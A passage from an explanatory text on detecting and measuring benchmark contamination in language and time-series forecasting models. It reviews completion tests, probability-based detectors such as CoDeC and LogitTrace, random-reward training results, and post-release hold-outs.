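AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench came out after both models, so neither could have trained on them. Yet when shown 80% of the text, Qwen completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and Llama completed three. Contest problems often end in stock phrases such as "Find m + n", which a model can guess, so a 10% completion rate does not prove a leak.

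Models can also complete some partly shown test questions outside mathematics. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports a similar audit that gave models 80% of each question. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B completed 23.1% of the questions exactly and Llama completed 19.9%.

A completion rate should therefore be compared with a baseline. When shown 60% of each problem, neither model completed any of the 130 new problems, which suggests a baseline of no more than about 2% for problems like those. But MATH-500's problems may have shorter or more predictable endings. Llama's 3.8% completion rate on MATH-500 provides a baseline on the same problems, though Llama might be worse at predicting mathematical text.

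The new problems help rule that out. Wu and colleagues also scored the continuations by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the true wording they share in the same order. On LiveMathBench, with 60% of each problem shown, Qwen scored 32.8 out of 100 and Llama 31.9. Qwen was barely better than Llama at guessing the endings of new problems, so its 51-point lead on MATH-500 is strong evidence that its training data contained many MATH-500 problems.

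A model may remember a question without remembering its answer, so Wu and colleagues also checked whether the continuations contained the correct answer. When shown 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 53.6% right and Llama 3.1 8B got 2.4%. This Llama model is a weak comparison because it solved only 1.6% of the complete problems. The instruction-tuned version, a better comparison, solved 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% of the truncated ones, so a model can sometimes get the answer without the whole question.

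The AIME results are easier to interpret, although they cover few problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved four AIME 2024 problems when given the full text, and four at each of 80%, 60% and 40% of the text. On AIME 2025 it solved five with the full text, one with 80% and none with less. Hiding more than half of a problem should make it harder, unless the model has memorized it.

As with table rows, failing to complete a question proves much less than completing it. Minerva Math came out in 2022, so it was available to Alibaba when it trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model completed only one of the 272 problems when shown the first 60% of each, but that doesn't show whether it trained on the other 271.

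Later training can also hide memorised text. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3, the next generation, before and after Alibaba trained it to follow instructions. When shown 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen3-14B-Base completed the wording of 43.6% of the problems, while the finished Qwen3-14B completed 7.4%. An outsider with access only to the finished model would have found much weaker evidence of memorisation.

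### Random rewards on fresh arithmetic

To find out whether memorised problems explained the gains from random rewards, Wu and colleagues needed problems that Qwen2.5 could not have seen. They wrote a generator called RandomCalculation. It starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100, and with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It then builds longer expressions by joining two earlier ones with +, −, × or ÷. There are 1,000 problems for each length from one to 20 steps. One of the five-step problems is

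45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81² = 8586.00036544592.

A model will almost never get all those decimals right, so Wu and colleagues gave partial credit. If a is the model's answer and b is the correct one, the mark is

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For the problem above, an answer of 8586 gets almost full marks and an answer of 8600 gets about 0.50.

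Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on another 300. With correct marks on its answers, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of its 16 attempts before this training. With random marks, it made small, unstable gains on five-step problems, which mostly disappeared on ten-step problems. With reversed marks, its performance collapsed. They concluded that contamination explained the large gain on MATH-500, since mathematical ability alone should have produced a similar gain on the new problems.

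But freshness is not the only difference between RandomCalculation and MATH-500. RandomCalculation's problems don't require a model to interpret a situation or choose a method. Its score measures how close an answer is to the correct one, while MATH-500 counts only correct answers. The comparison between correct and random rewards is also uneven, because correct rewards could take any value from 0 to 1 while random rewards were either 0 or 1.

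The tests also differ in how much untapped ability the model had on each. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the questions in Alibaba's standard chat format and 72.2% without it. Any training that taught the model to cope with the format could therefore have raised its score by about 21.6 points, almost exactly the gain that random rewards produced. Wu and colleagues recognise this effect but regard the 72.2% as largely recall. A better control would be newly written competition problems that match MATH-500 in difficulty, format and marking.

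### Other explanations for the random-reward gains

Researchers have raised Qwen's score in several ways without teaching it any mathematics. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt with irrelevant text improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over Alibaba's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that reinforcement learning studies often use baselines that are too low. They argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least exceed what a better prompt achieves on its own.

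*Spurious Rewards* originally explained the effect of random rewards by clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, so the rule never restricts its increase because no probability can exceed 1. Random rewards may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write. According to Shao and colleagues, they strengthened Qwen's habit of reasoning in computer code. Wu and colleagues accept the mechanism but think it strengthened memorised answers.

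In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains, and found similar gains in Llama and QwQ models. They propose that random rewards do little damage to a strong model because it gives few wrong answers that could be rewarded. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues instead attribute the gains to the training algorithm. Random rewards left performance flat with some algorithms, as one would expect, but could raise or lower it considerably with the widely used PPO and GRPO.

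*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports that rewarding only the form and length of an answer raised scores on test sets newer than Qwen2.5, with or without clipping. These rewards are not random, but the result shows that a model's score can rise on unseen problems without any information about which answers are correct.

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B on puzzles about newly defined mathematical operations, which they chose because the model was capable at them but showed no sign of contamination. Even when shown 80% of each question, the model could not complete any of them. Training with random rewards raised its accuracy from 27.2% to 53.6%, and training with correct rewards raised it to 82.4%. Part of the gain from random rewards was probably better formatting, because rewarding only the format raised accuracy to 37.2%. Memorised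 questions are an unlikely explanation for the remaining 16.4 points.

The newest evidence comes from OLMo-2, an open model whose developer released versions from many stages of training. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these versions on freshly generated arithmetic word problems. They took one version from the end of general pretraining and another from just after the developer switched to a more selective mixture of data, and trained both on the same answers with the same random marks, 16 times for each set of answers. When both were trained on answers written by the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. In its best run, the later version rose from 13.5% to 57.0%.

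In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The model can't have learned arithmetic from meaningless questions and random marks, so the training must have brought out an ability it already had.

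Fresh problems rule out memorised test items but not task contamination. The data OLMo-2's developer introduced at the switch included material aimed at particular tasks, and random rewards produced large gains only after the switch. The model may have been trained on similar word problems, and random rewards may have helped it use that training.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also supports the memory explanation for Qwen. It tracked perplexity while models trained on rewards for incorrect answers. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math became better at predicting the answers and worse at predicting the full text. Llama and OLMo became worse at both. One would expect this if the training had made memorised answers easier to retrieve, though a model that was simply becoming more confident in its own solutions might show something similar.

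*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, notes that the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models, and says it is still an open question what caused the gains from random rewards. Whatever the cause, the completion results are good evidence that Qwen2.5's training data contained MATH-500 problems.

### Tests that use token probabilities

A model may assign high probability to a memorised text without producing it, as in Kotawala's experiment with invented market returns. Several tests therefore measure how well the model predicts the test item. The simplest calculates the item's average log-probability per token, L(x), much as Kotawala did for candidate values, and flags the item if L(x) is above a threshold. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, because even a model that has not seen a text can predict its easy words. Another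 version adjusts for how compressible the text is, since repetitive text is easy to predict.

The threshold is hard to choose. A model can easily predict the sentence "What is the next number in the sequence?" whether or not it has seen a particular test, while a memorised item with unusual wording may still have a fairly low score.

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, tried to avoid this problem with a method called CoDeC. It measures the model's confidence in an item, then measures it again after placing one or more other items from the same dataset in front. If the dataset is new to the model, the extra items show it the style and format, so confidence should rise. If the model has memorised the dataset, the extra items teach it little and may disrupt its recall, so confidence should fall. For each item x,

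Δ(x) = L(x after other items) − L(x alone),

and the dataset's CoDeC score is the share of items for which Δ(x) is negative.

Suppose a model has not seen dataset A, which has plain wording, but has trained on dataset B, which has unusual wording. The log-probabilities below are invented.

| Item | A: alone | A: after another item | Δ | B: alone | B: after another item | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
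| 1 | −0.40 | −0.25 | +0.15 | −0.80 | −0.95 | −0.15 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.30 | +0.20 | −0.90 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| 3 | −0.35 | −0.38 | −0.03 | −0.70 | −0.82 | −0.12 |
| 4 | −0.45 | −0.25 | +0.20 | −1.00 | −0.95 | +0.05 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.40 | +0.15 | −0.85 | −0.90 | −0.05 |

A likelihood threshold of −0.60 would flag every item in A and none in B, which is exactly wrong. CoDeC gives A a score of 1/5, or 20%, and B a score of 4/5, or 80%. (Five items are too few in practice. Zawalski and colleagues found that about 100 give a stable estimate.)

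The researchers tested CoDeC on models with public training data. When they compared a dataset from a model's training data with one published later, CoDeC gave the training dataset the higher score 99.9% of the time. The figure was 75.7% for plain likelihood, 78.5% for Min-K% and 89.6% for the compression method. The training datasets were mostly large collections such as scientific papers, so the result may not fully apply to a small benchmark on the web. As a more direct check, the researchers fine-tuned four models on chosen datasets, and the CoDeC scores rose above 90% each time.

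A high CoDeC score still doesn't prove that the model saw the test items. After Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on some questions from the academic test MMLU, its score was also high on MMLU questions they had left out. OLMo 7B's scores for its training datasets rose sharply within about the first 2% of its training, before it could have seen most of the documents in them. CoDeC seems to detect familiarity with a kind of text, and that familiarity could come from test-data contamination or task contamination.

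Scores for unseen datasets are usually below 20% but can reach 60%, especially when the items are so varied that seeing one helps the model little with the next. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign and recommend comparing several models on the same dataset.

Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, using Pythia-1.4B as a reference because its training data predate both MATH and GSM8K. Their GSM8K variant, GSM8K+, keeps the word problems but redefines addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

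| Model | MATH | GSM8K | GSM8K+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 14.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26.3% | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9% | 28.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 51.2% | 34.9% | 0.0% |
| Falcon3-3B-Instruct | 70.8% | 78.1% | 0.0% |

All four newer models scored well above Pythia on the two public benchmarks. Senatorov and colleagues infer that models could solve much of the MATH test set from memory, but the scores don't establish that, because they measure falls in confidence rather than correct answers. A model could also be familiar with a benchmark for legitimate reasons. For example, most of the 7,043 GSM8K problems the researchers used must come from the set that OpenAI published for training, since the official test set has only 1,319.

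Falcon3's CoDeC score was 78.1% on GSM8K but 0.0% on GSM8K+, which contains the same word problems. Each GSM8K+ item also defines the new operations, so an example probably helps the model predict these definitions, and that gain can outweigh any disruption to its memory of the problem. A low CoDeC score can therefore mean that the items share a format that is new to the model, even if the model has seen their content.

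### What the provider reveals

CoDeC and likelihood thresholds need the probability of every token in a text that the evaluator supplies. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for a model with public weights. A company that runs its model on its own servers may provide only the probabilities of the most likely tokens in the model's answer, or none at all, as was the case with Anthropic in Kotawala's tests. Answer probabilities can show whether a model is unsure of a figure, but they don't directly give the likelihood of a supplied question.

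| What outsiders can obtain | Tests they can run |
|---|---|
| Answers only | Completing partial questions, repeating a question to see how much the answers vary, changing the numbers, comparing scores on old and new items |
| Probabilities of tokens in the answer | The above, and measuring confidence in an answer |
| Probabilities of all tokens in a supplied text | The above, likelihood thresholds and CoDeC |
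| Weights | The above, and tests of the model's internal activity |
| Training data | Searching for the items |

Even the tests in the top row may fail if the model refuses to continue a partial question or has learned to answer questions rather than complete text.

*LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that requires access to a model's weights. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the test converts the activity at each layer into probabilities for the digits 0 to 9 at the point where the answer begins. The model may be recalling the answer if one digit clearly leads in an early layer, and may be calculating if the preference develops gradually. He, Zhao and colleagues trained a small neural network to distinguish the two patterns.

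They also compared LogitTrace with older tests on problems they had reworded or translated into French. The table shows the share of contaminated problems that each test flagged for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column shows false alarms on clean reworded problems.

| Test | Original | Reworded | French | False alarms, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the question | 100.0% | 16.7% | 12.2% | 3.7% |
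| Perplexity | 87.6% | 29.2% | 10.8% | 0.4% |
| Similarity of repeated answers | 64.7% | 62.6% | 26.4% | 45.3% |
| LogitTrace | 95.6% | 63.1% | 20.0% | 2.2% |

The perfect score for completion was guaranteed, because He and colleagues labelled a problem as contaminated only if the model could complete it. Their sample therefore leaves out any problem that a model trained on but could not reproduce.

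The contaminated problems also came from MATH-500 and older AIME contests, while the clean ones came from AIME 2025, Minerva Math and LiveMathBench. Minerva Math is older than the Qwen models that He and colleagues tested, although they say that all the clean sets came out after the models. More importantly, LogitTrace may have learned partly to distinguish easy problems from hard ones. Qwen2.5 does much better on MATH-500 than on LiveMathBench, and a model might settle on an answer early because a problem is easy.

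He and colleagues addressed this by fine-tuning a model on problems that LogitTrace had mostly classified as clean. After fine-tuning, LogitTrace flagged 45.1% of them, up from 2.2%. Training on a problem can therefore produce the pattern that LogitTrace detects, whatever the problem's difficulty. But the fine-tuned model could complete 78.5% of the problems exactly, so LogitTrace missed many that a simpler completion test would have caught.

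### How later training weakens the signals

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detection methods on models they had deliberately contaminated. They trained the models on half the questions in each of six benchmarks, then checked whether each method could distinguish that half from the other.

The experiments began with models that had not yet learned to write out long reasoning. Fine-tuning on test questions with worked solutions raised scores and left traces that several methods could detect. Reinforcement learning then made those traces harder to detect with all the methods, even when it used only clean questions. Most of the score inflation remained, so the models had retained what they learned from the test questions.

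Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned advanced reasoning models on test questions and worked solutions as the final training step. Benchmark scores rose a lot, but most detection methods did little better than guessing from the start. The models had also become more confident on the unseen half of each benchmark, so there was little difference between the seen and unseen halves to detect.

The unseen questions were similar to the ones in training, so a model that has learned how to solve such questions may respond to both halves in the same way. Spiesberger and colleagues likewise found that training on half of a murder-mystery benchmark raised accuracy just as much on the other half. Methods that look for memorized items will miss this kind of learning. If a model has had extensive reasoning training, a negative result from these methods is therefore very weak evidence that its developer kept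 the test out of training.

### Was it seen, and how much did it help?

Even proof that a model trained on a test does not show how much this raised its score. The model may have trained on an item without retaining it, or memorized an item it could have solved anyway. Training on similar questions may also raise a model's score, even if it never saw the test.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect on the score directly by controlling what the models saw. Each of its 2,048 tasks has a code and four possible values, one of which makes a short database query or Python program work correctly. Singh assigned the correct value privately, so a model cannot work it out from the task. A model that has not been told which value is correct should be right 25% of the time.

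Singh split the tasks in each domain into halves and trained two adapters, which are small sets of additional parameters, for each model. One adapter learned the correct values for one half and the other adapter learned those for the other half. Every task therefore had an exposed version of the model and an unexposed one. The effect of exposure is

effect = average of (accuracy with the exposed adapter − accuracy with the unexposed adapter),

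taken over all the tasks. Because each task serves as its own comparison, the result can't arise from the exposed tasks being easier.

| Model | Domain | Unexposed | Exposed | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Database queries | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Database queries | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 |

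The effects were almost the same when Singh reworded the tasks. They were still between 2.8 and 5.6 points when Singh renamed the tables, columns or data fields.

These gains are small given that each correct value appeared 64 times in an adapter's training data. If a model has learned a share k of the values and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + 0.25(1 − k), which is 0.75k above chance. An effect of 3.22 points corresponds to learning about 4% of the values, and 10.66 points to about 14%. A perfect detector of exposure would have flagged all of these tasks, even though the models answered most of them incorrectly.

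The size of the effects depends on Singh's settings. Singh appears to have run the adapters at well below full strength, and one model generated its answers with a lot of deliberate randomness. Singh also trained only one adapter for each combination of model, domain and half, and warns that the results do not estimate the effect of ordinary contamination from the web. The experiment shows that exposure can raise a score, but researchers can't use its figures to correct another model's score.

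For a real benchmark, the effect of memory on the score also depends on what the model could do without it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when shown the first 60% of each. Suppose it had also memorised the answers to all the problems it completed, and could solve a share s of any set of problems without memory. By the earlier formula m(1 − s), memory would add 5 points to its score if s were 90% and 38 points if s were 30%, but the completion test would give the same result in both cases.

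A comparison with new problems does not settle the matter either. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on MATH-500 and only 7.0% on LiveMathBench. But the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which shows much weaker signs of exposure, also fell, from 43.6% to 3.0%, so much of Qwen's drop must come from LiveMathBench being harder. To measure how much the leaked problems helped, researchers would need a version of Qwen2.5 trained without them, and only Alibaba has the data to make one.

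## Does testing only on data newer than the model solve the problem?

Evaluators who can't inspect a model's training data can instead use a post-release hold-out, which tests the model on figures that did not exist when it came out. A model released in December 2025 cannot have memorised the temperature in Lyon on 3 March 2026, because nobody had measured it yet. Evaluators therefore don't need a statistical test to establish that a correct forecast came from something other than memory of the outcome.

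The guarantee covers only a fixed version of a model without outside help. Anyone can download a model with public weights and keep it unchanged, but a company that runs a model on its own servers may update it without renaming it. A model with web search can look up the temperature as soon as someone publishes it.

### Release dates and stated cutoffs

Data from after a model's stated knowledge cutoff offers a weaker guarantee. Outsiders usually can't verify the cutoff, and the developer may have used newer text in later stages of training. GPT-3 models did suspiciously well on Li and Flanigan's central-bank texts, even though those texts were officially released after the models' cutoff.

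Testing only on data from after a model's public release date makes its true training cutoff irrelevant. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, point out that a model published in 2025 cannot contain an observation from 2026, whatever its internal cutoff was. This method excludes data from the months between cutoff and release, much of which is probably clean, but the evaluator does not have to trust anyone's claim about the cutoff.

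The observations themselves have to be new. If someone builds a benchmark in 2026 from share prices for 2023, the file is new but a model may have memorised every price in it.

### The same archives for training and testing

Evaluators need to test time-series foundation models, for example, on data newer than the model because the standard benchmarks draw on the same public archives of weather, electricity, traffic and market data that developers use for pretraining.

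Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the use of 401 datasets across the publications on 22 models. Only 6% of the datasets, or about 24, appeared in no model's pretraining or fine-tuning data. Lag-Llama and Timer, for instance, were pretrained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that served as supposedly unseen test data for Chronos and TimesFM. Comparing all four models on that dataset would be unfair to Chronos and TimesFM.

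Overlaps are also hard to spot. One set of electricity records appears as "Electricity" in two collections and as "ECL" in another. Another dataset, "Elecdemand", contains part of the Australian data with the values divided by 1,000. Two collections have car-ride datasets that cite the same source, but one contains Uber's rides and the other Lyft's.

Keeping the test series out of the training data may not be enough, because different series often move together. Meyer and colleagues trained two versions of a small model on seven stock indices, including Germany's DAX and Japan's Nikkei, along with unrelated series. One version's stock data ended in December 2019 and the other's in December 2020. The researchers then used both versions to forecast the American S&P 500 during the COVID-19 crash of 2020. Neither version's training data included the S&P 500.

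Up to 1 May 2020, the version with the later data had an average error of about 190 points, compared with 217 for the other. It did better in eight of ten training runs. From May onwards the two were almost equal. The model may have learned from the extra data how markets moved in those particular weeks, but it may also have learned what a crash looks like, which would help in any crash. A third version trained on an earlier crash could have separated these explanations. The ten runs also cover only one event.

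Meyer and colleagues also describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid. A model's forecasts of metro use had an average error of 439 when its bus, road and train data stopped before the test period, and 248 when that data continued through it. A hold-out that begins after all the models' training data ends also prevents this kind of leakage.

*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of Moirai, a forecasting model from Salesforce. The original version's training data included some of the benchmark's 23 test datasets. Aksu and colleagues trained the second version on the benchmark's separate pretraining collection, which has about 230 billion data points and does not overlap with the test datasets.

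According to Meyer and colleagues' summary, the original model's average percentage error was lower than the clean model's by 8 points on short forecasts, 15 points on medium ones and 29 points on long ones. The advantage was 4 points for the smallest version of Moirai and 34 points for the largest. Their table repeats some figures under two dataset names, so these averages may be somewhat off. On one Seattle traffic dataset, the largest version's error on medium-length forecasts was 33% with leaked data and 85% without. But on a taxi dataset, the clean model had the lower error, 60% compared with 71%.

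The comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from memory of the test figures. Aksu and colleagues had removed whole datasets from the clean collection, so the original Moirai had also trained on older data from the same roads and taxis, which the clean collection lacked.

### A detector for forecasting models

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, tried to detect leaked datasets without access to the training data. They fine-tune a model briefly on a suspect dataset and record how far its error falls and how much its parameters change. If ℓ₀ is the error at the start, ℓ the error after some training and w the distance the parameters have moved, the model's efficiency is approximately

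a = [(ℓ₀ − ℓ) / ℓ₀] / w.

Suppose one model cuts its error by 20% while its parameters move a distance of 0.5, and another needs a distance of 2 for the same improvement. Their efficiencies are 0.4 and 0.1. The first model may have adapted easily because it had already trained on the dataset, but an easy dataset would have the same effect. To account for this, the method runs the same procedure on reference models that have never trained on time series, including one trained only on photographs.

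Li and colleagues tested the method on six forecasting models and 137 datasets, using the model developers' documentation to decide which datasets were contaminated. The best version scored 0.125 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on contaminated and clean datasets, was 60.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better than the simpler methods they tried but was too inaccurate to establish whether a particular dataset had leaked.

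On 50 datasets from TIME, a newer benchmark, the detector classified 292 of 300 combinations of model and dataset as clean. All 300 were supposed to be clean, so a detector that never flagged contamination would have scored higher. If the false-alarm rate was as low in the main experiment, a balanced accuracy of 60.3% would mean that the method detected only about 23% of the contaminated datasets.

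### Thirteen forecasters on data from 2026

Moghadasi and Ghaderi avoided the need for detection by using only test data from 2026. They tested six pretrained models from the Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai families, all of which they say came out before 1 January 2026. They compared these with four classical statistical methods and with three machine-learning models that they trained separately on each group of series.

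The data covered Wikipedia page views, weather and air quality from Open-Meteo, Danish electricity, and exchange rates from the European Central Bank. Each method received the history up to the end of 2025 and forecast the next 48 hours for hourly series, 14 steps for daily ones, 13 weeks for weekly ones and 8 months for monthly ones.

The main error measure was the mean absolute scaled error,

MASE = average error of the forecast / average error of a seasonal naive forecast on the earlier data.

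MASE divides a method's error by the error of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season ago, such as the same hour yesterday. This puts page views and temperatures on a common scale. The table shows the lowest average MASE for each type of method.

| Group | Series | Classical | Trained on the group | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, daily | 500 | 0.928 | 0.870 | 0.689 |
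| Wikipedia, weekly | 500 | 1.499 | 1.202 | 1.073 |
| Wikipedia, monthly | 500 | 0.746 | 0.786 | 0.620 |
| Weather, hourly | 300 | 1.191 | 1.093 | 1.043 |
| Air quality, hourly | 379 | 1.024 | 0.903 | 0.895 |
| Electricity, hourly | 46 | 1.045 | 1.227 | 1.155 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | 2.405 | 2.539 | 2.390 |

Moghadasi and Ghaderi based their verdicts on average ranks, because a single odd series can ruin an average error. (One Danish series recorded hydroelectric output in an area with practically no hydroelectric plants. Dividing by its near-zero variation raised two models' average error on electricity about a million times, until the researchers removed it.)

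By this standard, pretrained models won five of the seven groups. Theta, a simple classical method, ranked first on electricity, though the best pretrained models were statistically tied with it. On exchange rates, no method was distinguishable from the seasonal naive forecast.

Pretrained models can therefore forecast well without having seen the outcomes, though the size of their advantage depends on the comparison. On air quality, the best pretrained model had 12.6% lower error than the best classical method but only 0.9% lower error than N-BEATS, a model trained on the air-quality histories. On weekly Wikipedia traffic, the advantage was 28.4% over classical methods and 10.7% over the best model trained on those series.

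### Familiar data without remembered outcomes

Moghadasi and Ghaderi expected some property of the series to explain where pretraining helped most, but neither of the properties they measured did. Wikipedia traffic and exchange rates were about equally irregular, yet pretraining helped a lot with one and not at all with the other. Weather had the strongest seasonal pattern, but pretraining helped with it only moderately.

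The training data was a better explanation. According to its developers, TimesFM's pretraining data is mostly Wikipedia page views, roughly 100 billion data points ending in late 2023. Wikipedia traffic was also where pretrained models improved most over classical methods.

To check whether this was a coincidence, the researchers ranked the six pretrained models against each other on every series. TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better than Chronos models on Wikipedia traffic and 0.09 places better on the other series. This difference is small, but it is very unlikely to be chance if each series is independent evidence. TimesFM's advantage over Chronos is larger on a randomly chosen Wikipedia series than on a randomly chosen non-Wikipedia series about 56.5% of the time, compared with 50% if familiarity made no difference.

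All the models forecast the same series, so TimesFM's edge can't come from Wikipedia traffic being easier to forecast in general. It could still come from TimesFM's design, if that design suits series with sudden spikes. The result also comes from only one familiar domain, however many series it contains. On monthly page views, which TimesFM had also trained on, the newest Chronos model had a slightly lower average error (0.620) than both TimesFM models (0.621 and 0.623).

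If familiarity is the cause, one reading is that contamination, in a form close to task contamination, remains even when the test data are newer than the model. Benchmark scores are supposed to show how well a model forecasts kinds of series it has not seen before, and a model trained mostly on page views has already seen this kind.

TimesFM may instead have learned something useful for forecasting Wikipedia traffic. Interest in a celebrity's page may jump on the day of their death and fade over the following week, and a model trained on thousands of such cases should forecast the next one better.

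As with practice on generated problems, whether the training is legitimate depends on what the score is meant to show. It is legitimate if the score is meant to predict accuracy on Wikipedia traffic, but it inflates a score meant to predict accuracy on unfamiliar series.

To find out what the model learned, a developer could train two copies of TimesFM, one with Wikipedia page views and one without, and compare their forecasts of Wikipedia traffic from 2026. If the copy trained on page views were more accurate, familiarity with that data would be the cause. Testing both copies on Wikipedia pages created after 2023 would show whether the advantage depends on knowing the traffic patterns of particular pages, and testing them on another website's traffic would show how much of the advantage carries over.

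Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose a benchmark that sorts its domains by whether they were in each model's training data. This would work only if developers disclosed much more about that data. It may also be hard to find domains that are new to every model. The pretraining collection that Aksu and colleagues published includes several sets of web traffic and more than two billion observations from ERA5, the source of the weather series here.

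### A live test of economic estimates

For language models, the equivalent of a post-release hold-out is a live test, in which the model answers before anyone knows the outcome. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran one on sixteen American economic indicators, including GDP, consumer prices and housing starts. Four language models with web search estimated each figure every hour in the weeks before its official release. The releases ran from 1 December 2025 to 5 May 2026.

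The researchers compared the models with the consensus of professional economists surveyed by Bloomberg. They scored each estimate by how well it predicted the stock market's reaction to the release. Let r be the actual change in share prices around the release, and r̂ the change implied by the gap between the model's estimate and the consensus, given how prices have reacted to such gaps in the past. The score is

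[Σr² − Σ(r − r̂)²] / [Σr² + Σ(r − r̂)²].

A model that always repeats the consensus has r̂ = 0 and scores 0. Better estimates score above 0. The maximum is 1, but even perfect estimates would score below that because share prices also move for other reasons.

GPT-5 tied with the consensus, scoring 0.004. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen models scored below it. The models tended to beat the consensus on production and housing and lose to it on spending and inflation. Consumer prices, retail sales and a second price index accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall.

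By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 recalled annual inflation accurately in Kotawala's closed-book test. The models and measures differ, but a backtest on old inflation figures could easily have made models look good at forecasting inflation.

Zhao and colleagues also let the models continue for five days after a release, and their estimates moved to the official figure. The models could apparently find the answer once it was online, so an evaluator who ran the test too late would have mistaken their ability to search for an ability to forecast.

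Some estimates changed before a release in ways that looked like reactions to news. On 8 April 2026, a government report showed an unexpectedly large fall in petrol stocks, and the Federal Reserve published minutes that warned of inflation. The same day, GPT-5 raised its estimate of March inflation from about 2.7% to about 3%, close to the figure published two days later. The model cannot have remembered either document, though one episode doesn't show which of them it used, if any. Models with web search could also have copied published forecasts, but the researchers checked for this in three ways and found no evidence of it.

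The number of estimates makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In a second test, the researchers simulated a one-dollar bet on each hourly estimate. GPT-5's estimates produced 1,423 bets in one GDP window, but all of them depended on the same GDP figure.

### Falls in accuracy after the cutoff

Evaluators also use dates to look for contamination. If a model does worse on questions from after its cutoff, they may conclude that it had memorised the older ones. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026), in *Test of Time*, found that this drop depends heavily on how the questions are written.

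In one study, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 1,643 multi-step reasoning questions based on mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025. Across eight models and both subjects, accuracy was on average 2.19 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after a model's cutoff than on questions from earlier papers.

The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing terms from the abstracts of 400 of the papers. This time accuracy fell after the cutoff, by 0.7 points for o4-mini, 1.5 for Llama 4 Scout and 2.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With about 2,000 blanks split between the two periods, differences of this size could be chance. But accuracy fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three other models tested on papers from an earlier benchmark.

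Rewording existing questions had a similar effect. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worse on newer problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but the clear decline disappeared after o4-mini reworded the problems without changing their solutions. On multiple-choice questions about news events, rewording reduced GPT-4o-mini's fall from 7.6 points to 5.0 and turned GPT-4's fall of 1.0 into a rise of 2.8.

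In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 40 papers that were definitely in OLMo-2's training data and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of fill-in-the-blank questions and 17.5% of reasoning questions about the same papers.

So a model can have trained on the source of a question without its accuracy falling after the cutoff, and Zhang and colleagues warn against treating a steady score as proof that a test is uncontaminated. The leaked text may not have helped the model answer. Having read an abstract helps a great deal with filling in its blanks, but much less with a long derivation.

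A fall doesn't prove contamination either, because newer questions may be harder. Roughly,

fall in accuracy = boost from leaked material + increase in difficulty.

If leaks add 3 points to the score on old questions and the new questions are easier by 5 points, accuracy will be 2 points higher on the new questions despite the contamination. Zhang and colleagues could not explain the rise they found, but suggested that recent papers may include more trivial results.

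### What fresh data costs

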